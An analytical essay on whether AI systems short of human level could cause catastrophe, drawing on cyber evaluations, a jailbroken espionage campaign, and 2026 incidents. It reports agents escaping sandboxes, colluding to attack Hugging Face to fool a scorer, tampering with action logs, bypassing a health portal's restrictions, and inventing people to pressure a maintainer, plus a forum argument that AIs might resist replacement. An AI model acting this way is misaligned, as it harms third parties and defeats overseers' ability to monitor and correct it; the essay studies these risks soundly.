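Claude was trained to refuse such work, so the operators told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to the operators. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as going from searching for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator worked for two to ten minutes.

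This division of labour closely matches the one the argument describes. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. It was still useful because people could check its results and discard the bad ones.

The campaign is less clear evidence that AI makes possible attacks that were impossible before. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professional, and the group relied mostly on standard hacking tools that anyone can get, so it could probably have attacked some of these organisations without AI. Claude mainly supplied labour, which let a few people run many intrusions at once. Anthropic claims that less experienced groups could now carry out attacks on this scale, but a campaign by professionals cannot establish that. The figures are Anthropic's own, and the operation stole information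 rather than causing a catastrophe.

Controlled tests give a better idea of what a model can do without a skilled operator. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

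AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished one network in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in three. With only ten attempts each, the difference could be due to chance. But the later version was also the first model to finish a second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

Small changes in a model's reliability at each step greatly affect how often it completes a long chain of steps. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of them to finish three times in ten, and at 98.4% to finish six times in ten. In practice, some steps are harder than others, and models get stuck at particular ones. "Cooling Tower" tests attacks on industrial equipment, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer systems it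 had to get through first. Its failure is therefore little evidence of whether it could attack the industrial equipment. If a person had helped it past that point, it might have done the rest well.

AISI's networks are easier targets than most real ones. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has access. AISI cannot say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

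Tests on real software have since strengthened the case. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes an evaluation carried out with OpenAI's cooperation. One set of 226 challenges uses current software and devices with no deliberately planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the process, including one in a widely used database system that would let an attacker with network access to a server run commands on it.

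Irregular's smaller tests also show which steps remain hard. Astra succeeded every time at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for Sol. Its success rate at evading detection was 52%, almost the same as Sol's 51%. Getting better at finding flaws would not help much if attacks kept failing because defenders noticed them. Neither model solved any of the hardest of the 226 challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI makes stronger claims about Astra and hardened browsers, so it is still uncertain how well Astra does against good defences.

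### Objections and replies

Many critics accept that a model can help with a dangerous step but doubt that it adds much to what people could already do. If a free model offers the same help, they argue, withholding a new one protects nobody. This argument depends heavily on the baseline, because marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to a chosen baseline. Suppose ten successive models each made the hard step in the example 26% more likely to succeed than the model before. Every developer could truthfully say that its own model added little, yet together they would have raised the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.5. Comparing each model with the tools of a fixed year, such as 2023, would reveal the whole increase. However, the Frontier Model Forum notes that a fixed baseline becomes less useful as the world changes, and it considers the right choice an open question.

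AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail closed models at hacking. Two leading open-weight models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as closed models released four to five months earlier. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A closed model's marginal risk may therefore be large at release and small within a year, though AISI does not assume that open-weight models will match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly.

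Critics also say that dangerous work depends on practical know-how that nobody can get from a chatbot. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports this for novices in biology. The objection is much weaker for trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and may lack something else. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can also get more out of AI, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. However, there are far fewer experts than novices, and most experts have no wish to harm anyone. Whether AI adds more danger by helping a few experts a lot or many novices a little depends on numbers that nobody has measured well. The objection hardly applies to hacking, because the model can carry out the work itself.

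Defenders gain from the same skills, and Anthropic gives this as its reason for continuing to release models that criminals can misuse. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the espionage campaign. The companies whose software Irregular tested will be able to fix the flaws that Astra found. But a fix protects people only once they install it, and an attacker needs to find only one organisation that has not. The benefit to defenders therefore depends heavily on who gets the skill first and how long they have it before others do, which is one reason developers restrict early access to models that are good at hacking. AISI describes the four to seven months before open-weight models catch up as preparation time for defenders. After that, attackers can use models with similar skills that the developer cannot monitor or withdraw. Biology may favour the attacker more,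 because protecting people against a new disease takes longer than installing a software update.

The last objection is that people could recover from a catastrophe of this kind, unlike extinction or a permanent loss of control. This is correct, and most people who hold the view would agree. The objection limits what the argument proves, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to release a model that could contribute to thousands of deaths. It also doesn't cover the case where a person uses AI to take power permanently. Carlsmith's conditions for a dangerous system include planning and strategic awareness, and a person or government could supply both. But taking power this way would involve many hard steps, with an opponent trying to stop it at each one, so a single skill would probably not be enough.

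### Whether weak general systems would do the damage first

yrimon's forum post *Weak AGIs Kill Us First* makes a related claim about systems that are general but not very capable. It argues that attention to superintelligence distracts from these weaker systems, which could cause a disaster sooner, for example by bribing people into starting a nuclear war. The weapons already exist, so the system would not have to invent anything. Unlike the systems in the examples above, it would act for its own ends.

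The post describes two abilities that a system might acquire at different times: getting away with things its developers would forbid, and building a more capable successor that shares its goals. A system with only the first ability risks being replaced by its developers' next model, which might have different goals. It might therefore make a desperate attempt to stop that model, even with little chance of success. This contradicts Karnofsky's expectation that hostile systems would wait for a good opportunity, because a system that is about to be replaced may never get a better chance.

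An attempt of this kind could do a lot of damage even with no prospect of taking over, and it would give people an unmistakable warning. How likely it is depends on whether the system has lasting goals of its own. According to the post, there is no particular reason to expect AI systems to quickly develop a purpose that persists across conversations, since developers do not train for it directly. One commenter doubts that a system would refuse to help build its successor merely because it was unsure its goals would survive. An assistant trained to complete whatever task it is given might improve the next model without considering whether its goals would carry over.

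Another commenter suggests that fooling a missile crew with faked video is "probably not that hard", but gives too little support for the claim. Deceiving one crew is a single step, and countries with nuclear weapons have strong reasons to require several other steps before a launch.

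## The view that access and reliance matter more than ability

A missile crew is dangerous because of the weapons it controls, whether or not its members are intelligent. Marcus similarly argues that an idiot with access to the nuclear codes could destroy the world.

In 2023 Gary Marcus was most worried about what he called "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used and able to act in the outside world. Language models had posed little problem as a laboratory curiosity, but criminals had become interested in them, and a company called Adept had just raised $350 million to let them operate almost any software. Marcus did not think these models were close to AGI, and admitted he had no idea how likely a disaster was.

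On this view, the harm a system can do depends mostly on what it controls, how fast it acts, how many copies share a fault and whether anyone can step in. A mediocre system that runs a power grid could do more damage than a brilliant one that only writes text for one careful researcher.

If a faulty system does harm at a steady rate, the total harm is that rate multiplied by the time people take to stop it. A system that acts ten times as fast therefore does ten times the harm, the same increase as if staff took ten times as long to respond.

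Shared faults matter because they make failures happen together. Suppose 1,000 organisations each use an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten systems fail on a typical day, and more than 25 fail on the same day less than once a century. If all the organisations use the same model and one shared fault causes every failure, all 1,000 systems fail together on about one day in 100, and none fail on the other days. The average is ten failures a day in both cases, but a country that can cope with ten might not cope with 1,000.

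### A trading failure and a false alarm

Two failures of ordinary automated systems help to separate access from ability, because neither system was intelligent in any useful sense.

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after a software error on August 1, 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated and described the cause in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's order router, which filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to the exchanges, still contained an old function, "Power Peg", that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to detect when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function.

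In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so when orders with that setting arrived, the missed server ran the old function. That function had no working counter, so it kept sending orders to the exchanges after the customers had received all their shares. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades.

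The final loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. If the loss had built up evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff later saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that would stop the orders.

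Engineers tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. One attempt made things worse: they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to run Power Peg too. The SEC concluded that Knight's staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A more intelligent router might have detected that the orders were complete, but a simple comparison of the orders going in and coming out would also have revealed this.

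The other failure could have been far worse. On September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the alarm. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected an error and, instead of passing the warning to his superiors, waited for confirmation that never came.

The warning system could not launch anything by itself, so Petrov had time to doubt its false alarm. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had passed the warning on, so the case does not prove that he prevented a war. But it does show how fragile this protection can be, since he had to break protocol to provide it. Having a person check a machine helps only if that person is willing to disbelieve it. Better systems may weaken this protection, because an officer who has seen a system be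 right a thousand times has less reason to question the next alarm.

### Catastrophes at different levels of AI

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sorts several dozen scenarios by how capable the AI is and by who or what causes the harm. It counts only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe.

| Level | Description | Examples of catastrophes |
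|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | May be superhuman in some areas but cannot improve itself | An accident in critical infrastructure; a wrong command to a robot army |
| Young AI | Around or somewhat above human level, and starting to improve itself | An AI kills people to gain control, or causes a disaster to escape confinement |
| Mature AI | Has taken control of the Earth | An AI pursues a worthless goal at humanity's expense; two AIs fight each other |

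With narrow AI, the danger depends on how many machines a fault or an attack affects and how powerful those machines are. In one scenario, a computer virus has enough AI to trick people into installing it and to adapt to different hardware. It could cause a global catastrophe by affecting billions of robots or a very small number of nuclear weapon controls. Even if the virus never improved, it would become more dangerous as people built more machines that could hurt someone.

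This partly supports the access argument. However, Turchin and Denkenberger expect the risk to peak after an AI starts to improve itself and before any AI has gained global power. They leave the probability of each scenario to future work, so the length of their list is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe from narrow AI is.

### Systems that nobody could stop

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that act too quickly and irrevocably for people to intervene. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier. Critch and Krueger (2020) quote this warning in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* and develop a general concept for AI that people cannot stop.

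"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" defines an AI system as "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to. A system can become prepotent after people have started using it. It can also consist of many programs that do not cooperate with one another.

Critch and Krueger argue that prepotent AI would probably be fatal to people by default, because people can survive only within narrow ranges of temperature, air pressure, radiation and other conditions, whereas machines can work under the sea or on Mars. If a change to the planet went on long enough and no one could stop it, it would probably push one of these conditions outside the range people can survive.

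Prepotence does not require general intelligence. A virus can kill an animal without being more intelligent, because it only has to get past the immune system and copy itself quickly. An AI that copied itself and used up resources faster than people could respond might be dangerous for the same reason. The other capabilities Critch and Krueger suggest are much more demanding. They include doing better science and engineering than the world's top experts combined, and persuading whole nations to give up control of their resources.

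The virus comparison shows that general intelligence is unnecessary in principle, but a virus relies on its host's cells to make copies. Software can easily copy itself onto computers, but it would need mines, factories and power stations to transform the Earth, and people currently run these. A self-copying system could become unstoppable only if people had already automated much of the economy or if it could do so itself. In 2020, Critch and Krueger thought that existing AI posed no existential risk because its capabilities and uses were too limited.

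### Slow routes to catastrophe

Access can also grow through thousands of separate decisions, none of which looks dangerous. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, an existential catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. That shock could be fairly small, just as the failure of one power station can spread through an electrical grid.

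Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Attackers use networks of hijacked household devices against power grids, governments watch nearly everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People might manage any one of these problems alone, but each makes the others harder to solve.

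Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment rather than a forecast. She allows for partial recoveries, so her hypothesis holds only if damage builds up faster than societies repair it. She explains how that could happen but does not estimate how likely it is.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any accident or attack. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work. Wages make up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose both their wages and their influence as customers. Governments might also become less responsive, because a state that lived on taxes from AI companies could depend less on its citizens, as states that live on oil revenue already do.

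Everyone involved might have a good reason for each step. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that does not, and countries face the same pressure from rivals. Obvious remedies could create new problems. For example, if the state paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen even if every AI system reliably did what its users asked.

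They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but have little say in what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. In them, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often resisted new technology or changed its direction. He still warns that people's expectations about AI could cause a major conflict before the most advanced systems exist, just as a false rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers believe it.

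The objection is fair, although both accounts mention resistance. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance and the government responds by increasing it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could help states predict and shut down protests, and that automated security forces would not refuse orders as soldiers sometimes do. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, because workers who strike while the economy still needs them have far more leverage than people who protest after AI has replaced them.

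### The case that people can limit AI's power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor also separate ability from power, but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world while remaining tools. It takes time to invent a method, turn it into useful products and get people to adopt them. In safety-critical work, adoption lags decades behind what is technically possible, because organisations and regulators move slowly. If AI gets its power from access, and people grant access slowly, they can limit its power without limiting its ability.

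Narayanan and Kapoor expect that, in the median outcome, people and organisations will stay in control and a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They still take accidents and misuse seriously, and they think harms such as mass surveillance and concentrated power deserve more attention if AI is a normal technology.

A forum reply, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that AI differs from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. This is plausible, since slow adoption in the past may partly reflect how unreliable the systems were. A hospital that waited years to adopt an error-prone system might adopt a much better one quickly.

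The hopeful conclusion also depends on preparation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the same two writers replied to a critic who thought AI's emerging abilities could justify restricting what companies release. They prefer to make society more resilient to attacks and failures, but they acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in this.

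### Whether the damage stays local

Most failures caused by too much access are much smaller than a catastrophe. Knight's loss was less than half a percent of $100 billion. The fault moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, but the wider market survived, partly because other firms were not running the same software. Carlsmith's point about nuclear accidents also applies here, because Knight's router did nothing to spread itself or prevent people from switching it off.

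These limits come from the system's surroundings, not the system itself. A system that controlled nuclear weapons would have no comparable limit, and a fault in a model used by most banks could affect all of them at once. The access argument is therefore strongest for the fairly small number of positions where one mistake is irreversible, and for systems that many organisations share.

People also learn less from small failures than one might hope. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem but didn't consider more broadly whether its systems could send orders by mistake. People who expect warnings to prevent a catastrophe are assuming that organisations will learn more from them than Knight did.

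Reliance, unlike access alone, makes recovery harder. Knight could have disconnected its router for far less than it lost by waiting. Switching off a system that runs a power grid could itself cause a blackout, especially if the people who used to run the grid have left. Operators might therefore keep running a system they knew was faulty.

### Ability as a way to gain access

The access argument is less convincing if it treats access as independent of ability. People tend to give more responsibility to systems that do better work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to strengthen this tendency. A system that is good at hacking can also gain access that nobody gave it, so a sandbox that contains one model may not be secure enough for its successor. In 2026, agents reached real networks that their developers had not meant them to reach.

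AI systems can also gain access for reasons other than ability. Investors backed Adept while Marcus and others were complaining that language models produced false information, and businesses may adopt a mediocre system because it is cheap. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe may last longest in strictly regulated places such as nuclear plants. Slow adoption there offers less protection if people quickly let AI write software and read email, because both can provide a route into more sensitive systems.

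A useful system cannot realistically be isolated completely, because someone has to read its output, and a persuasive system might influence that person. Ability and access therefore tend to multiply each other's effects. For example, an internet connection matters more when the model is better at hacking.

### Whether gradual loss of control needs near-human AI

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) rates the competence of the AI in a gradual loss of control as "variable", but its example begins with AI capable enough for widespread use, which then displaces people from their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI even closer to human level, with machines that outcompete people in almost every role, from manual work to companionship. In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, AI systems handle their own maintenance and even do creative work.

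An AI system can compete with people without being better than they are. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people already use AI to make stories, songs and pictures that fall short of the best human work, because it is cheap and can adapt to each person's taste. Firms may also stop training people for jobs they expect AI to take over, which would make the firms dependent on AI sooner. Turchin and Denkenberger place the rise of a non-human economy before human-level AI. People could therefore lose a good deal of influence to systems that are worse than they are at many things.

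It would be much harder for AI below human level to permanently end people's influence over the state. Even the worst governments in history have needed people to work, pay taxes and staff the police, which has limited how badly they could treat the population as a whole and stay in power. That limit would disappear only if AI could run the economy and the state without people, including the power stations and factories that AI itself needs. GPT-6 Astra, which completed fewer than a tenth of the professional tasks in the GDPx test, is a long way from that. But a large number of specialised systems might manage it together, even if each one tested well below human level.

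## What the 2026 incidents show about systems short of human level

The three views disagree about what an AI system must be able to do on its own before it can cause a catastrophe, whether people or other systems can supply the abilities it lacks, and whether early harm stays recoverable.

| View | What the system must do unaided | Who supplies the rest | Whether early harm is recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
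| Near human level | Plan, persuade, hack and manage resources well enough to defeat people | Copies of the system, which add numbers | Yes, until a system can resist correction |
| One dangerous skill | The hardest step of a harmful project | A person with bad intentions | Usually, though thousands may die first |
| Access and reliance | Very little | The organisations that connect the system and depend on it | Only where someone can still step in |

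Between April and July 2026, AI agents in four sets of tests broke into, or tried to break into, the systems of real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. These incidents are therefore a better guide to what agents do on their own than the 2025 espionage campaign, which people directed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of two of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The other was an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

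To measure the limits of what the models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It also ran the agents without the instructions and automatic reviewer it uses in its products, and relied on a sandbox to contain them. The agents had no direct internet access, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages.

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Some had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and while looking for ways to cheat, these agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in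 the shared service. Between July 8 and 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts, such as one in Fortune (2026), had said that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject flags that they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have earned full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

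Between July 11 and 13 the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one worker to administrator-level control in several parts of the company's infrastructure.

Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Its staff investigated with an open-weight model on their own hardware because AI providers' safety filters could not distinguish people responding to an attack from attackers.

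### Three other sets of tests

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, Anthropic searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that six of 141,006 test runs had led to break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. The models' task was to find hidden data on fictional networks. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the filters and monitoring that protect its public models.

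In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it had found under the fictional target's name. It obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the site removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the last run, an internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

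The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access to make its tests realistic, and switched off the developers' hacking filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

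Sol's two actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. This rate is not comparable with the much lower one in Anthropic's tests, because AISI counted attempts as well as break-ins, and its agents had a hard task and an open connection. AISI's runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

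OpenAI was testing an agent on ordinary research questions about public spending on medicines when, on June 18, an Australian government portal blocked the agent from some of the information it requested. The portal publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent got around the restrictions, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but the portal holds no individual medical or financial records. Three other Australian agencies may also have been affected. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests that this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

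### Below human level, but by which measure?

All the named models in these incidents were almost certainly below human level by the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, since even newer models finish few professional tasks. But they were at or above human level at hacking. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found flaws that the software's makers did not know about, which most skilled adults could not have done.

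Their judgment was much worse. METR's investigators had more material than any human team could have got through in the six days they had, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. It missed a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

Mythos 5's faulty reasoning mattered more. It noted early on that publishing its malicious software would be wrong if it were on the real internet. It then decided that it wasn't, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the whole environment was staged. Opening the accounts it needed also took so much effort that, in Anthropic's view, a human participant would probably have realised that the exercise had become real.

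METR could not run the internal research model, which powered about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Sol's poor judgment is therefore only indirect evidence about that model.

Testing one copy of a model may also show little about what many copies can do together. METR believes the agents achieved things as a group that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved, even if it ran for a very long time. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others persuaded agents with little computing budget left to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' chances of passing. Over 90% of the agents that had been active on the message board for some hours joined the attack once it began. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they wanted to help the group.

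People who think danger begins near human level could reasonably cite this attack as support. It required delegation, persuasion and long-range planning as well as hacking, and the group of agents was closer to human level than any single agent in it. The attack also makes it more plausible that copies would cooperate, as Karnofsky assumes, because these agents cooperated without anyone telling them to.

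The group was still poorly organised by human standards. Its members sometimes duplicated work or fell into conflict. By July 13 they had not found a general way to fool the scorer, though a large share of them had stopped abruptly the day before, for reasons METR could not establish. METR used Sol to analyse the group's teamwork even though Sol had taken part in the attack, so METR warns that Sol may have exaggerated how impressive the coordination was and cannot rule out that it lied.

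### Skill or access

Anthropic's incidents are best explained by the access its models had. The models used basic, well-known techniques against weak defences and did not deliberately try to escape. Checking the connection before the tests began would have prevented all three break-ins. A more capable model in a properly closed environment would probably have done less damage than these models did in an open one, as Marcus's argument implies.

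The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI never gave the agents internet access and they gained it through their own skill. After OpenAI repaired the shared service in early July, agents found another way out within days. A model that was worse at hacking would probably have stayed in the sandbox, however hard it tried to pass. Of the four cases, this one most strongly supports the view that one dangerous skill is enough, and it weakens any version of the access argument that assumes only people can grant access.

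OpenAI's choices still contributed a great deal to the incident. The agents all used one shared service, and many had budgets that let them run for days. The unsolvable tasks also mattered. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. AISI also suspects that near-impossible tasks push agents towards misconduct, and errors in some of its prompts had made its task look impossible. But some of its agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

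Training also contributed. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found cases in which the model had earned rewards for cheating or for probing the computers around it. Such probing became more common during one training run. Nobody intended to teach this, but it made the agents prone to use their hacking skills where they had no permission.

OpenAI believes its usual safeguards would have made a large difference. In experiments after the attack, the software and instructions from its products cut the models' tendency to attack forbidden infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked. These are the company's own preliminary results, and METR did not examine the safeguards, though it thinks the hacking filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. If the results hold up, the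 way a developer sets up a model can greatly change how dangerous it is, even when its skills and network access stay the same.

In the AISI case, the agent could write and publish malicious code, but it failed at the decisive step, which was persuading one cautious person to accept the code. This fits the arithmetic of the hardest step, except that the obstacle was a person, who might not stop a more persuasive model. AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several of its cases.

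Nobody has made public how the agent got into the Medicare portal, so it is impossible to tell whether the intrusion took skill or merely exposed weak security. The case still matters because the agent only had to look up statistics, and it should have reported that the figures were unavailable. The other incidents began with instructions to hack something, so a model might plausibly have confused a real target with a practice one.

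The usual argument about a dangerous skill assumes that a malicious person supplies the goal and planning the system lacks. At Hugging Face, the agents supplied these for one another. Their goal was only to get a passing grade, but it was enough to sustain a serious attack for days.

### Whether people noticed in time

The belief that weaker systems are safe depends heavily on people noticing harm and correcting it. On this point the record is poor.

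| Incident | When it happened | When the tester discovered it | Did those affected notice by themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Yes, and disclosed it on July 16 |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | July 24 | No, in at least two of three cases |
| AISI's tests | July 25–28 | July 28 | Yes, in the most serious case |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | August 11 | No |

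OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. Around May 26 an internal team saw agent activity on an earlier message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff took the service offline, fixed the problem they had found and let the tests resume on July 7.

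Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Incident responders did not realize at the time that the agents were communicating, so they treated the problem as a software fault. Knight Capital had made much the same mistake after its loss in 2011.

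Even after the attack, the cause was not obvious. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried that the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. It identified the cause three days later, after other agents attacked OpenAI's own systems and set off an alert.

Telling the victims took even longer in Australia. OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion 54 days after it happened, then took another 30 days to report it, by email to a public mailbox. OpenAI said it had spent the time validating and investigating the facts. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the delay unacceptable and said the government would also investigate why its own systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), citing emails and texts, reports delays and worries in Canberra too.

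AISI did much better. Its security staff spotted unusual traffic on the morning of July 28 and ended all the runs within an hour. But the detection was as much luck as design, because it came from general network monitoring and AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. The misconduct had begun three days earlier.

The incidents also provide some evidence about the treacherous turn. At least 20% of the agents in METR's transcripts expressed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in places, by making it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. The successful cases METR found were small and obvious tests. Systems nowhere near able to defeat humanity thus made clumsy attempts to conceal what they were doing, which gave developers the early warning they could hope for on Christiano's gradual view.

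This is limited reassurance, because the agents in the cases METR saw tried to fool an automatic scorer and wrote out their plans in reasoning that people could read. An agent trying to fool people would be more likely to succeed if it left its plans out of that reasoning. OpenAI also reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors, but METR found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. The two statements may refer to different runs, but anyone who relies on such logs to catch a deceptive model would want to know whether they do.

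### How far these cases were from a catastrophe

None of the incidents came close to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The known harm is stolen credentials and data, a lot of repair work and badly shaken confidence. The incidents provide almost no direct evidence on the largest question, whether a system below human level could permanently take control from humanity, because no agent is known to have tried.

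The 2026 incidents show that a system with judgment well below human level can still break into real organisations without help from a malicious person. Serious unauthorised action therefore does not require human-level AI. The incidents do not refute the more careful claim that an existential catastrophe would require it.

The damage was limited in large part because of what the agents were trying to do. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face supplies models and datasets to many other organisations. The agents edited some of its private code and proposed a change, which never took effect. With different aims, they might have tampered with files that others download, which could have led to many more break-ins. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful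 in other circumstances. People who emphasise access would point out that the outcome depended on which systems the agents happened to reach, and that the same carelessness might have done much more harm in a hospital network or a power company.

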